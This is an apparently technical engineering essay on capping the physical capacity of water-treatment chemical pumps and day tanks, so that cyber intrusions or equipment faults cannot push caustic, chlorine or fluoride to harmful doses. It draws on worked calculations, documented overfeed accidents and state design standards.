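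Suppose the example plant has a caustic pump that can deliver 80 L/h, about twice what it needs on a normal day. At a flow of 300 m³/h, it can dose at most 204 mg/L. That gives a pH of about 10.6, which is unpleasant but below the action level. No setpoint could bring the water to pH 11 at this flow, but that may not hold at other flows.

At night, though, the plant may treat only 75 m³/h. Flow pacing would normally slow the pump to match, but the calculation of the maximum deliverable dose assumes that the controls fail to do this. The same 80 L/h then goes into a quarter as much water, so the dose is 816 mg/L.

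MassDEP also requires at least two feeders for each chemical system, so that one can take over from the other. If the controls can start both at once, the calculation has to include both.

| Water flow (m³/h) | Dose with one pump at full output (mg/L) | pH | Dose with both pumps (mg/L) | pH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 204 | 10.6 | 408 | 11.6 |
| 240 | 255 | 11.0 | 510 | 11.8 |
| 150 | 408 | 11.6 | 816 | 12.2 |
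| 75 | 816 | 12.2 | 1,632 | 12.5 |

With one pump running, the water exceeds pH 11 when the flow falls below 240 m³/h, or 80 percent of normal. With two pumps, it exceeds that limit at any flow, and at 75 m³/h it reaches the pH at which injuries have been documented. The first calculation showed the pump to be safe only because it used the daytime flow.

The comparison should use the lowest water flow at which the chemical pump can run. If the pump can keep running after the water stops, the comparison should use the amount of chemical that collects in the standing water. In an hour, an 80 L/h pump adds 61 kg of sodium hydroxide, enough to bring 240 m³ of the example plant's water to pH 11.

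MassDEP's *Emergency Report Form 1* (2008), a sample report for utilities to follow, describes a fictional accident of this kind. An operator leaves a caustic pump in manual mode after maintenance. That night the storage tank fills and the water pumps shut down as they should, but the caustic pump keeps running. The first customers to use water in the morning get water above pH 12, and about 15 of them suffer burns. The high-pH alarm works, but nobody has connected the device that would have phoned an operator.

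### What the clearwell adds

The time the clearwell provides depends partly on how fast the overdose enters it. The following estimates assume that the tank is full, starts at the normal 100 mg/L, and mixes incoming water instantly. If the plant could really deliver 11,100 mg/L at 300 m³/h, the water leaving the clearwell would reach pH 11 after about 14 minutes. With a single 80 L/h pump at the night flow of 75 m³/h, it would take about 16 hours.

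Sixteen hours is long enough for the next shift to arrive and test the water. But real tanks mix unevenly, so some customers could receive water close to the full 816 mg/L much sooner. A cautious engineer would therefore compare the harmful level with the dose at the injection point and treat any dilution in the clearwell as extra safety margin.

### Why a multiple of the normal dose is not enough

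In Massachusetts, MassDEP's design rules say that a motor-driven pump with adjustable pulleys should not be able to deliver more than 20 times the optimal dose (2,000 percent). MassDEP's permit reviewers ask about the same limit for caustic pumps, using the *Water Supply Facility Checklist for Potassium Hydroxide (KOH) or Sodium Hydroxide (NaOH)* (2009).

The rule would have excluded a pump able to multiply the dose by 111, the increase set at Oldsmar. At the example plant, however, it would still permit a dose of 2,000 mg/L, which would produce a pH of 12.6, above the level at which injury has been documented. MassDEP illustrates the rule with a chemical whose optimal dose is 2 mg/L, for which the pump may deliver up to 40 mg/L. If that chemical were chlorine, the pump could exceed the department's action level of 25 mg/L.

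The gap between a useful dose and a harmful one varies with the chemical and the water. At the example plant, the harmful dose of caustic is two and a half times the useful dose. No single multiple fits every case, so a plant has to do the comparison for each chemical on its list.

### Accidental overfeeds

Plants have overdosed the public by accident, and the causes say a good deal about what a limit on dosing has to cover.

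On April 25, 2007, people in Spencer, Massachusetts, reported skin irritation and burns after their morning showers, according to CBS News' *Lye In Water Blamed For Burns, Rashes*. The next day, UPI (2007) reported that at least 93 people had been hospitalized. CDC's *Descriptions of Selected Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water* later estimated that 145 people had chemical burns. After routine maintenance, someone had left the treatment lines on a manual setting, and too much sodium hydroxide entered the water overnight. An alarm went off at the plant, but there was no system to notify staff who were off site. CDC does not give the pH that reached the taps. MassDEP's sample report, written the following year, describes an accident so similar that the department probably had Spencer in mind, but the pH in the report is not a measurement from the town.

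The regional authority that supplies Boston said the same day that it raised pH with sodium carbonate, not sodium hydroxide (MWRA, 2007). It said it added this dry chemical with feeders that continuously weigh the amount. Sodium carbonate is a far weaker alkali. Even 11,100 mg/L in pure water would give a pH of about 11.7, compared with 13.4 for the same concentration of sodium hydroxide. A pH of 11.7 is still too high, but it is below the level of documented injury.

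In June 2021, four months after Oldsmar, a customer in Oxford, Massachusetts, reported slippery water in the shower and a skin rash. The water company found a pH of 10 in parts of the system and 11 at one location, compared with the normal 7 to 7.5, according to WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation*. A faulty valve had let in potassium hydroxide, which is chemically similar to sodium hydroxide. A pH probe that should have shut down the water pumps failed to detect the problem, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Aquarion Water to pay $13,500 for Oxford potassium hydroxide leak*, which put the amount released at eight gallons. At the example plant, eight gallons of caustic on top of the normal dose would raise about 150 m³ of water, or half an hour's production, to pH 11.

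Fluoride has caused similar accidents. *Acute fluoride poisoning associated with an on-site fluoridator* (Vogt, Witherell and colleagues, 1982) describes a farmers' market at a Vermont elementary school where 22 people suffered nausea and vomiting after drinking beverages made with the school's water. The water contained 1,041 mg/L of fluoride, about a hundred times MassDEP's action level, probably because someone had accidentally left the school's own fluoride feeder running continuously.

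*Outbreak of acute fluoride poisoning caused by a fluoride overfeed, Mississippi, 1993* (Penman, Brackin and Embrey, 1997) traces the poisoning to a faulty feed pump that let a 4 percent fluoride solution siphon into the town's reservoir. A saturator, a tank in which water dissolves solid sodium fluoride until it can hold no more, produces a solution of about the same strength. MassDEP exempts saturators from its rules for critical chemicals, which seems lenient given this case.

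Two of the four accidents involved equipment left running when it should have been off or under automatic control, and the other two involved chemical getting through faulty equipment. None began with a high setpoint, so a software limit on the setpoint would not have prevented them. A smaller pump might have reduced the harm in Spencer and at the school, but it would not have helped with the valve in Oxford. The engineer therefore has to calculate the maximum deliverable dose for every route from the tank to the water, including a stuck valve or a siphon.

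A traditional analysis could have dismissed the combinations of events at Spencer and Oxford as too improbable to worry about. In Spencer, a pump was in manual mode while the building was empty, and an alarm reached nobody. In Oxford, a valve and a probe failed together.

Nobody seems to know how often overfeeds happen. Brunkard, Ailes and colleagues, in *Surveillance for Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water*, counted 36 American outbreaks linked to drinking water in 2007 and 2008. A chemical caused only one, the sodium hydroxide overfeed in Massachusetts. But health agencies report outbreaks voluntarily, and an event counts only if at least two people fall ill. The Oxford overfeed, with its single reported rash, would not qualify, and neither would an overfeed that staff caught in the clearwell. The count is therefore a minimum for accidents that hurt people and does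 not include near misses.

### Too little chemical

A bad setpoint can also be too low, which a maximum limit doesn't prevent. With its sodium hydroxide setpoint at zero, the example plant would send out water at about pH 6.0, below the regulatory range. This wouldn't burn anyone, but acidic water corrodes pipes, and Health Canada describes raising the pH as one of the most effective ways to keep lead and iron out of tap water. The harm would develop slowly, and customers would be unlikely to notice anything.

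Losing the disinfectant is more dangerous. In March 2008, an estimated 1,300 people in a Colorado community fell ill with *Salmonella*, about nine times as many as the Massachusetts overfeed burned, and one died. According to the CDC account, animals had probably contaminated a cracked storage tank. The state had allowed the system to distribute its groundwater untreated, so no chemical feed had failed. But a town whose hypochlorite setpoint went to zero would be just as exposed to a cracked tank like this one.

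An overdose of one chemical can also make a normal dose of another insufficient. WHO advises a pH below 8 for effective disinfection with chlorine, so a caustic overfeed upstream of disinfection could leave microbes alive even if the chlorine reading looked normal.

Limiting the pump's capacity can make an underfeed more likely. If the engineer sizes the pump for typical water and the source turns more acidic one spring, the pump may run at full output and still leave the pH too low. The calculation therefore also needs a minimum, which is the dose that keeps the water safe on the plant's worst day, at its highest flow. At the example plant, the maximum dose must be between that minimum and 255 mg/L, and the same pump must not be able to exceed the maximum at night, when the flow drops to 75 m³/h.

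## Sizing pumps so that they cannot deliver a harmful dose

Once a plant's operators know what dose would be harmful, they can install pumps too small to deliver it. But the pumps must also be large enough to meet the plant's highest demand for the chemical.

### Where the proposal came from

WaterISAC, the water industry's center for sharing security warnings, published advice on pump sizing almost four months before the Oldsmar incident. Its bulletin *’15CFAM’ is More than FUN with Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE)* (October 13, 2020) notes that either an attack or a failed component can cause an overdose, and suggests choosing a pump size that makes an overdose much less likely. It gives no method for choosing the size. Its wording is also slightly off, since a small pump reduces the amount of chemical delivered after a bad setpoint but doesn't make the bad setpoint less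 likely.

Andrew Ginter argued in WaterWorld that if the pipe from the lye tank can pass only twice the normal amount, an attacker who asks for a hundredfold increase will certainly fail. He credits the example to the National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy, which the US Department of Energy published in June 2022. In *A National Secure-by-Design Strategy*, Wright, Bochman and Ohrt (2023) explain the thinking behind that strategy more generally, writing that engineers can "adjust capacities, and tolerances" early in a design to reduce the harm an attack could do. Their water example is a $50 time-delay relay, not a smaller pump. The principle therefore has official backing, but the factor of two relies on Ginter's account.

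Ginter is a vice president at Waterfall Security, which sells unidirectional gateways, devices that let data out of a plant's control network but not in. His colleague Machtemes (2023) makes a similar argument in *Engineering-Grade Security For Water Systems*, asking whether you would rather trust your life to a boiler with mechanical relief valves or to one with a longer password. He also recommends the gateways. Ginter is well placed to know the US DOE's Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy, because he co-hosts the podcast behind Waterfall Security's *Engineering-Grade Security in the US DOE Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy*, and the guest, Cheri Caddy, led the strategy's development. But Ginter gets a detail of the Oldsmar incident wrong, saying the intruder used a Microsoft Teams account instead of TeamViewer.

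Waterfall doesn't sell the pipe, so the commercial interest probably matters little there. It matters more in the next step of his article, where he cites the doses that a narrow pipe still allows as a reason to buy a gateway.

### Testing "twice normal" on the example plant

The example plant normally doses 100 mg/L of sodium hydroxide, and its 80 L/h pump can deliver at most 204 mg/L by day, which comes close to Ginter's rule. At that dose, the pH reaches only 10.6, just under the action level, because the water's bicarbonate absorbs most of the excess. If the raw water's acidity came instead from a strong mineral acid, as in some mine drainage, and the water had no carbonate buffer, the acid would use up only the first 100 mg/L. The other 104 mg/L, or 2.6 millimoles per liter, would remain as free alkali. The pH would then be 14 + log₁₀(0.0026), or about 11.4, so the pump would be unacceptable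 even though its maximum dose is the same multiple of the normal dose.

With other chemicals, a limit of twice the normal dose can be needlessly tight. American utilities usually aim for 0.7 mg/L of fluoride, and the Massachusetts action level is about 14 times that. For a plant that doses chlorine at 2 mg/L, the action level is about 12 times the dose. A chlorine pump that could only double its output might run short after a storm, when dirtier water uses up more disinfectant, and limiting it that tightly would not improve safety.

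The cap should therefore come from the harmful dose:

largest safe pump flow = harmful dose × lowest water flow ÷ solution strength

For the example plant at night, this is 255 g/m³ × 75 m³/h ÷ 765 g/L, or 25 L/h. A cautious engineer might choose 20 L/h, but the plant needs 39 L/h on an ordinary day.

### Equipment that limits the flow

An engineer has several ways to limit a pump, and each leaves something that a person at a keyboard can still change.

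| Limit | What sets the maximum | What someone at a keyboard could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller pump head or tube | Size of the plunger, diaphragm or tube | Speed, up to the most the motor and its drive can produce |
| Mechanical stop on stroke length | Position of the stop | Speed, and any stroke length short of the stop if a motor sets it |
| Fixed gearing with a constant-speed motor | Gear ratio and frequency of the power supply | When the pump runs and for how long |
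| Flow restrictor | Bore of the restrictor and the highest pressure behind it | Pump speed, and through it the pressure |
| Several small pumps | Size of each pump and how many can run together | Which pumps run, and how fast |

#### Smaller heads and tubes

The output of a plunger pump rises with the square of the plunger's diameter, so replacing a 20 mm plunger with a 14 mm one cuts the flow by about half. The output of a peristaltic pump depends on the diameter of its tube in roughly the same way. A smaller head has an advantage over other limits because in normal operation the pump runs near the middle of its range, where it is most accurate.

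The tube's bore limits how much a peristaltic pump can deliver, but staff regularly replace worn tubes, and some pump heads accept several bores. Fitting a wider tube raises the limit.

#### Stops on stroke length

In one of Ludwigson's examples, a pump rated at 6 gallons an hour has its stroke set to 80 percent, so it can deliver at most 4.8 gallons an hour even at full speed. Where a handwheel sets the stroke, a pinned collar or a padlock is enough to keep someone at the pump from turning it to 100 percent to solve another problem and forgetting to turn it back. USACE requires manual range adjustment on every feed system, and the engineer can lock that adjustment.

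If an electric actuator sets the pump's stroke, the mechanical stop has to be strong enough to stall the actuator. Some actuators limit their travel electronically, which is a software limit even though the moving part is mechanical.

#### Fixed gearing and variable-speed drives

An ordinary alternating-current motor connected straight to the power supply turns at a speed set by the supply's frequency, and a gearbox reduces that speed by a fixed ratio. The PLC can change how long a pump driven this way runs, such as 30 or 50 seconds in every minute, but it cannot make the pump go faster, so the pump can deliver no more than its output when running continuously.

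Connecting the motor directly to the power supply gives up smooth flow pacing, which most plants won't accept. They put a variable-speed drive between the two, and the drive's output frequency then sets the motor's speed. Many drives can go well above the 60 hertz of the American grid. Suppose the example plant's pump delivers its nameplate 80 L/h at 60 hertz, and the drive and the pump can both withstand 90 hertz. The pump could then deliver 120 L/h, for a daytime dose of 306 mg/L and a pH of 11.3.

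The drive's maximum frequency setting is only a software limit, and so is a maximum output entered on a small pump's built-in keypad. Designers should therefore calculate the maximum deliverable dose from the fastest speed that the motor, drive and gears can physically reach.

#### Flow restrictors

Ginter's narrow pipe is the best-known version of the idea and probably the least dependable. Ludwigson explains that pressure has very little effect on a metering pump's flow. A narrow pipe would therefore raise the pressure but barely reduce the amount of chemical delivered.

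The restrictor begins to limit the dose when the pump's relief valve opens and sends the excess back to the tank, so the maximum flow depends on the pressure at which the valve opens. For a thick liquid in a fine tube, flow is proportional to the pressure difference, so a restrictor that passes 80 L/h at 2 bar passes 160 L/h at 4 bar. USACE asks for relief valves that adjust over the pump's full pressure range, so a technician can double the dose by adjusting the valve with a wrench, without altering the pipe. Strong caustic is also much thinner when warm, so a tube sized in winter will pass more in summer.

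A restrictor makes more sense where chemical flows by gravity or from a centrifugal pump, because the pressure in those systems has a natural maximum.

#### Several small pumps

The usual arrangement, which Ludwigson calls duplex, has one duty pump and an identical standby. Each can meet peak demand alone, so together they can deliver twice the peak. He recommends three or more pumps mainly for very high flows or wide ranges, and his worked example uses two duty pumps and one standby, each able to supply half the peak.

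Splitting the work in this way also shrinks the excess. Suppose the example plant wants 80 L/h available at peak, with one spare.

| Pumps installed | Output with all running (L/h) | Dose at 300 m³/h (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 80 L/h | 160 | 408 |
| 3 of 40 L/h | 120 | 306 |
| 5 of 20 L/h | 100 | 255 |

With all five pumps running, the dose would just reach the harmful level, so the plant would still need a way to keep the spare from running with the others. But running all five by mistake would do far less harm than running two large pumps together.

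### Why design standards favor large pumps

Rules for designing feed systems mostly guard against too little capacity. The best known are the Ten States Standards, formally *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), from the Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board, whose members are ten states and Ontario. Among other states, the Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment took much of its *Design Criteria for Potable Water Systems* (2022) from the 2018 edition, and Connecticut has adopted the requirement that feeders supply the necessary amounts of chemical "at all times" and accurately throughout the range of feed.

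Designers size dosing pumps for the highest demand. *MIL-HDBK-1005/7A*, a US military handbook, bases capacity on the maximum expected instantaneous flow and dosage. The textbook *Water Treatment Plant Design, Fourth Edition* begins sizing with the dose each chemical requires. Utah's rule, as published by Justia, calls for both "maximum control and flexibility of treatment" and maximum safety for consumers and operators, but doesn't specify what to do when the two conflict.

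Generous sizing is reasonable, because a plant that runs out of disinfectant capacity during a flood can make people seriously ill. But the usual method can oversize the pump, because it multiplies the highest dose by the highest flow, and the two may never occur together. Suppose the example plant needs 150 mg/L in spring, when it treats 200 m³/h, and 100 mg/L in summer, when it treats 300 m³/h. Both seasons require 30 kg/h, or 39 L/h of solution. Multiplying the two maximums gives 45 kg/h, or 59 L/h, which is 50% more. An engineer with several years of daily records could instead size the pump for the largest combined demand that actually occurred, plus a margin, though a state reviewer would have to agree.

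Ludwigson also says many metering pumps can turn down to a hundredth or even a thousandth of their maximum output, so a modern pump can be far too large and still meter a small dose accurately. His design criteria call for capacity that meets or exceeds demand but set no upper limit. To keep dosing accurate, Massachusetts does not allow a pump to run below 10 percent of its dial setting at its normal dose, which in effect caps capacity at ten times that dose. At the example plant, ten times the normal dose would give a pH of about 12.3.

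### When the water itself changes

The strongest objection to a fixed cap is that some plants' water varies. Oldsmar's did, and Idaho National Laboratory gives this as the reason the plant had a wide range of sodium hydroxide settings available.

This cannot justify a setting of 11,100 mg/L. Even water saturated with carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure, roughly weak soda water, would need less than 1,400 mg/L of sodium hydroxide to turn the gas into bicarbonate. But smaller variations can still cause problems for a fixed cap, as the example plant shows.

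The needed dose turns the raw water's carbon dioxide into bicarbonate, bringing the pH to about 8.3. If the raw water contains 61 mg/L of bicarbonate and a varying amount of carbon dioxide, the dose that reaches pH 11 is roughly 73 mg/L plus 1.82 times the needed dose.

| Carbon dioxide in raw water (mg/L) | Needed dose (mg/L) | Dose that reaches pH 11 (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 50 | 164 |
| 110 | 100 | 255 |
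| 165 | 150 | 347 |
| 220 | 200 | 438 |

On any one day, the harmful dose is well above the needed dose. A fixed cap, however, has to exceed the needed dose for the most acidic water and stay below the harmful dose for the mildest. If the carbon dioxide varies between 55 and 165 mg/L, the cap must fall between 150 and 164 mg/L, a range of only 14 mg/L. If the carbon dioxide sometimes reaches 220 mg/L, no fixed cap will work, because the pump would need to deliver 200 mg/L to the most acidic water, and that dose would raise the mildest water above pH 11.

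Variable flow causes the same conflict. The pump must be large enough for the needed dose at the highest flow and too small for the harmful dose at the lowest. One pump can meet both conditions only if

harmful dose ÷ needed dose ≥ highest flow ÷ lowest flow

At the example plant, the left side is 2.55 and the right side is 4, so the plant needs 39 L/h by day but can tolerate only 25 L/h at night. For chlorine at 2 mg/L, the left side would be about 12, and a single pump could meet the daytime need while staying well below the night limit.

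The objection applies to caustic at plants with changeable water or a quiet night shift, and much less to fluoride or chlorine. Even for caustic at those plants, it rules out only a single pump with a single cap.

### Matching chemical pumps to water pumps

If the flow varies, the plant can divide its chemical feed the same way it divides its water. Suppose four fixed-speed pumps supply the example plant's water, each moving 75 m³/h. The engineer gives each water pump its own 20 L/h caustic pump, powered through a contact on the water pump's motor starter. Each caustic pump has power only when its water pump is switched on.

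The maximum dose is now 204 mg/L, however many of the four water pumps are running. Each caustic pump normally delivers about 10 L/h, in the middle of its range. Someone using the control system could still run all the caustic pumps at full speed, but only while all four water pumps are running.

Connecticut already allows a similar arrangement, with two sets of metering pumps where one set cannot cover the range. The drawback is that the plant has four caustic pumps to maintain, plus any spares it needs. The arrangement also depends on each running water pump delivering its 75 m³/h. A half-closed valve or a variable-speed drive on the water pump could reduce the water flow without reducing the chemical feed, and the dose would rise. A plant with water pumps that can run at reduced flow therefore also needs a flow switch.

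### Putting the upper range behind a key

If the water's chemistry varies, the plant can split its caustic feed into two stages and require a person to enable the second by hand. At 300 m³/h, a 47 L/h pump could provide up to 120 mg/L and stay connected all year. A second pump of 31 L/h would raise the maximum to 200 mg/L, but a locked hand valve on its discharge pipe or a key switch on its power supply would keep it out of use until someone unlocked it.

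When a test shows that the raw water needs more than 110 mg/L, an operator unlocks the second pump. Water that acidic can take about 273 mg/L before it reaches pH 11, so the 200 mg/L then available is safe. In the mildest water, the first pump's 120 mg/L is well under the 164 mg/L that would do harm. At this flow, an intruder who raised the dose to the maximum for whichever stage was open would still not bring the water to pH 11. Night flows would also need the matching described above.

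A locked stage also covers a wider range than a single pump could. If the water sometimes needs 200 mg/L, the engineer could raise the upper stage to 240 mg/L and still stay below 273 mg/L.

The weak point is that an operator may forget to lock the second pump again after using it. If it is unlocked in March and forgotten until June, 200 mg/L remains available for all that time in water that can safely take only 164 mg/L. One inexpensive remedy is a lock that holds its key while the valve is open, so that an empty hook in the control room shows everyone that the upper range is in use.

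The source may also turn acidic when nobody is on site. If the water suddenly needed 150 mg/L of caustic and the first pump could deliver only 120, the pH would settle near 7.1, which is within the recommended range, and the pipes would corrode a little faster until somebody arrived. A shortage of disinfectant could not be left that long, but disinfectants rarely need a locked stage because the gap between a useful dose and a harmful one is much wider than it is for caustic.

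Ludwigson distinguishes the flow a plant must handle now from the "ultimate" flow it may see decades later, and designers often leave room to upgrade. Leaving a bare concrete pad and a capped pipe for a future pump keeps the present maximum dosing capacity low, whereas installing the pump on the first day lets anyone who can reach the controls use its extra capacity.

### What defeats the cap, and how tests reveal it

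A pump's actual maximum output may differ from its specified limit, and the main way to check is a drawdown test. USACE requires a calibration standpipe, a clear vertical tube with volume marks, on the suction side of the pump. The tester fills the tube with chemical, closes off all other sources, and times how fast the pump empties it. An 80 L/h pump draws one liter in 45 seconds. USACE calls for a tube large enough for at least 30 seconds of observation at full stroke and maximum speed, the setting at which the pump's output must stay within the limit.

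Engineers designed these tests to prove that a pump delivers enough. The same readings will also show whether it delivers too much, if someone compares them with an upper limit as well as a lower one.

#### Siphoning

Chemical can siphon through an idle pump if the liquid level in the tank is above the injection point and the pressure at that point is low. This happened in the Mississippi fluoride poisoning. USACE calls this siphoning "downhill pumping" and warns that it can also damage the pump.

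Gravity can push a substantial flow of chemical through an idle pump. Suppose the caustic in a tank stands 3 meters above an injection point at atmospheric pressure, with 10 meters of 10 mm tubing in between. At 20 °C, about 50 L/h of 50 percent caustic would flow through the tubing if the idle pump offered little resistance. At the example plant's night flow, this would give a dose of 510 mg/L and a pH of 11.8. An operator, a PLC or a relay could not stop this flow by switching off the pump.

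A back-pressure valve helps stop gravity or suction from drawing chemical through the pump. A spring holds the valve shut until the pump pushes hard enough to open it, but the valve can stick or wear. Massachusetts asks for two in series where the tank sits above the pump, and it requires one even on peristaltic pumps, whose rollers normally pinch the tube shut. If the tank is below the injection point, chemical can't drain into the main by gravity, although a vacuum in the main could still draw it up.

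If the level keeps falling after the pump stops in a drawdown test, chemical is siphoning through the pump. USACE requires pumps to show zero flow at a zero stroke or speed setting and rejects any that fail. A pump can pass this test and still siphon later, because a short standpipe may put less pressure on the pump than a full tank does, and the injection point may be under more pressure during the test than at night. The crew should repeat the test with the tank full and the injection-point pressure at its lowest. They can use plain water before the first chemical delivery, which makes the test stricter because water flows much more easily than cold caustic.

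#### Standby pumps running together

Standards require a spare pump, even though running it alongside the duty pump can double the dose. *MIL-HDBK-1005/7A* requires a standby as large as the largest unit for any feed that a plant cannot interrupt. It also allows two chemical systems to share one spare where they can. Sharing saves money, but the spare has to be large enough for the larger system, so connecting it to the smaller one raises the maximum dose that system can deliver.

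USACE's tests run the pumps "singly and in unison" in every feasible mode. Two 80 L/h pumps drawing from one standpipe would take a liter in about 23 seconds, and the dose calculation should use this combined rate unless a physical device prevents the pumps from running together. A hand-operated transfer switch can do this because it connects a single power feed to only one pump at a time. If there is such a switch, the tester should command both pumps to start and confirm that only one does. A PLC program that prevents both from running would pass the same test, so the tester also has to inspect the wiring.

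#### A larger replacement

Pumps last for years, and the person who replaces one may not know that its capacity was deliberately capped. One of Ludwigson's exercises shows how easily someone could choose a larger replacement. An engineer needs 6 gallons an hour and finds two spare pumps in the warehouse rated at 8.5. The worked answer, which is correct by the ordinary standards of the trade, is that the larger pumps will do if they run at about 71 percent speed.

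If the example plant replaced its 80 L/h pump with one larger by the same proportion, the new pump's capacity would be 113 L/h. The maximum daytime dose would rise from 204 to 289 mg/L, and the resulting pH from 10.6 to about 11.2. The HMI would look the same, because flow pacing would run the new pump more slowly. A routine calibration at the normal setting would not reveal the change either.

A drawdown at full stroke and full speed would reveal an increase in the pump's capacity, since one liter would take 32 seconds instead of 45. The tester needs the original time for comparison, and USACE requires a written report of each test's time, volume and pressure. A plate beside the pump showing the maximum permitted flow and the reason for it would warn anyone replacing the pump. The purchasing specification should state the same figure as a maximum, because a supplier who sees "80 L/h" alone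 will assume that a higher capacity is better.

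## Limiting the strength and quantity of chemical on line

Besides choosing a smaller pump, an engineer can limit an overdose by using a weaker solution or by letting the pump draw only from a small tank that will run dry.

### Strength and pump size set one limit

The example plant's 80 L/h pump can deliver 204 mg/L by day because it draws 50 percent sodium hydroxide, which contains 0.765 kg per liter. A 5 percent solution contains only about 0.053 kg per liter, so the same pump at full speed would deliver about 14 mg/L. No setpoint could then bring the water near pH 11, but the plant also couldn't treat its water, which needs a dose of 100 mg/L.

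To get its normal dose from 5 percent solution, the plant would have to pump about 570 L/h. If the engineer then allows the same spare capacity as before, the pump's capacity rises to about 1,160 L/h and the maximum dose returns to 204 mg/L, so the weaker solution makes the plant no safer. Only the kilograms of chemical delivered per hour, which is pump flow multiplied by solution strength, limits the dose.

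In USACE's template, designers specify the minimum and maximum concentration on the suction side of the pump alongside the minimum and maximum flow for each type of feed. A designer worried about running short will size the pump for the weakest solution, but the worst overdose would occur when that pump is fed the strongest solution.

Sodium hypochlorite loses chlorine in storage, so the maximum dose a pump can deliver depends on how fresh the solution is. Suppose a pump is just large enough to deliver 4 mg/L of chlorine when the solution has weakened from 12 percent to 8 percent. On the day of a fresh delivery, it can deliver 6 mg/L. Under the 2012 Ten States Standards, available from the Minnesota Department of Health, operators are to adjust feed rates regularly to make up for the lost chlorine. An operator must then remember to turn the feed back down when the next load arrives.

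### When dilution helps

Dilution lowers the maximum dose only if the plant already has an oversized pump, or if the engineer chooses the strength first and then sizes the pump to limit the maximum dose. If the example plant already had a 1,000 L/h pump, the pump could deliver 2,550 mg/L with 50 percent solution but only 176 mg/L with 5 percent solution. The lower maximum covers the normal dose and would raise the pH to only about 10.3.

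Very small plants often have oversized pumps, because even the smallest suitable pump may be too large for a strong solution. The Ten States Standards and Montana's environmental regulator (Montana DEQ, 2024) do not allow a feeder to run below 20 percent of its range, or below 10 percent if it has two independent adjustments. Suppose a village well needs 0.1 L/h of strong hypochlorite and has a 1 L/h pump. The pump runs at 10 percent and could deliver ten times the normal dose. Diluting the hypochlorite to a third of its strength raises the pump's setting to 30 percent and cuts the maximum dose to 3.3 times normal.

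A sodium fluoride saturator produces a solution of about 4 percent, however much powder the staff add. A liter of that solution contains roughly a twelfth as much fluoride as a liter of the hydrofluosilicic acid that many larger plants buy. A solution no stronger than this still caused the Mississippi poisoning.

### When the wrong strength reaches the pump

A plant that dilutes its own caustic has a large pump close to a tank of strong chemical. If the 1,160 L/h pump, sized for 5 percent solution, drew 50 percent solution instead, the daytime dose would be about 2,960 mg/L and the pH about 12.8. A valve left open between the two tanks, or a batch mixed with too little water, would be enough to cause this. The 80 L/h pump could not deliver such a dose. If a PLC does the mixing, the strength of the solution becomes another setpoint that somebody can change.

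Buying the solution already diluted is safer. Many plants in cold places buy 25 percent caustic anyway, because 50 percent caustic begins to crystallize below about 15 °C. With no stronger caustic on site, the worst likely mistake is a tanker delivering 50 percent, which would multiply the dose by about 2.4. An operator can catch this with a hydrometer before unloading, because a liter of 50 percent caustic weighs about 1.53 kg and a liter of 25 percent about 1.27 kg. The Ten States Standards and Montana DEQ may both require a plant to provide for testing deliveries.

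Diluting caustic with hard water also deposits calcium carbonate, which can clog the dilution line and the injector, so the water often has to be softened first. Mixing strong caustic with water gives off a lot of heat. The Ten States Standards recommend pumping caustic undiluted all the way to the point of treatment. They recommend the same for hypochlorite wherever reasonably feasible, and diluting it with deionized or softened water where it is not. The Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment states no preference for undiluted feed and also accepts raw groundwater or process water for diluting hypochlorite.

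For the example plant, a smaller pump feeding 50 percent solution would limit the dose as well as dilution would, and fewer things could go wrong.

### How much a day tank can release

A pump sized to a safe dose can run all month without doing harm. If the pump is larger, the possible harm also depends on how much chemical is available to it, and design standards call for a large stock. The Ten States Standards specify at least 30 days' supply, which is 21,600 kg of sodium hydroxide at the example plant.

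A day tank separates the pump from most of the chemical stock. Staff fill it from the bulk tank, and the pump draws only from the day tank. When the day tank is empty, the feed stops regardless of the setpoint.

At the example plant's normal rate of 39 L/h, a 30-hour supply is about 1,180 L of solution, containing 900 kg of sodium hydroxide. Mixed through the full 5,000 m³ clearwell, that would add 180 mg/L. The water already contains its normal 100 mg/L, so the total would be 280 mg/L and the pH about 11.2, slightly above the action level.

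The same calculation works for any chemical:

mixed dose = normal dose × (1 + hours of supply in the tank ÷ hours of water in the clearwell)

The clearwell holds 16.7 hours of water at normal flow. The formula assumes that the whole tank empties into the clearwell before much water leaves, and that the water mixes completely.

| Chemical | Normal dose (mg/L) | Supply connected to the pump | Mixed dose (mg/L) | Harmful dose or action level (mg/L) |
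|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium hydroxide | 100 | 24 hours | 244 | 255 |
| Sodium hydroxide | 100 | 30 hours | 280 | 255 |
| Sodium hydroxide | 100 | 30 days | 4,420 | 255 |
| Chlorine | 2 | 30 hours | 5.6 | 25 |
| Fluoride | 0.7 | 7 days | 7.8 | 10 |

A day tank holding 24 hours' supply would keep the mixed caustic dose just below the harmful level, but only if the clearwell was full. With the clearwell half full, the tank could hold no more than about 13 hours' supply and would need filling twice a day.

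Fluoride allows a much longer supply on line than caustic does. The Arkansas Department of Health says that no more than seven days' supply of hydrofluosilicic acid should be connected to the feed pump. At the example plant, a week's supply of fluoride would stay below the action level, while caustic at the 30-hour limit would not. Hours of supply are therefore a crude basis for sizing a day tank, as multiples of the normal dose are for sizing a pump.

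### The tank limits the total, not the peak

The faster the tank empties, the more concentrated the overdose. At the example plant, a 4,350 L/h pump, large enough to deliver 11,100 mg/L, would empty the 30-hour tank in about 16 minutes. Only about 80 m³ of water would pass the injection point in that time, all of it at pH 13.4. The clearwell average would be near 280 mg/L, but part of the 80 m³ could reach the mains with little dilution.

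The 80 L/h pump would take nearly 15 hours to empty the day tank. At the night flow, with a full and perfectly mixed clearwell, the tank would run dry a little over an hour before the outgoing water would have reached pH 11, and the pH would peak at about 10.9. That margin is too small to rely on, but without the day tank the dose would keep rising until somebody noticed.

The day tank is therefore a useful backup, but it can't adequately replace a pump of moderate size. An engineer who can afford only one should usually choose the smaller pump, because it limits the concentration at the injection point, where uneven mixing doesn't matter.

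An empty day tank also stops the normal dose, and losing hypochlorite is more urgent than losing caustic. A low-level alarm can warn staff, provided someone receives it.

### What standards require

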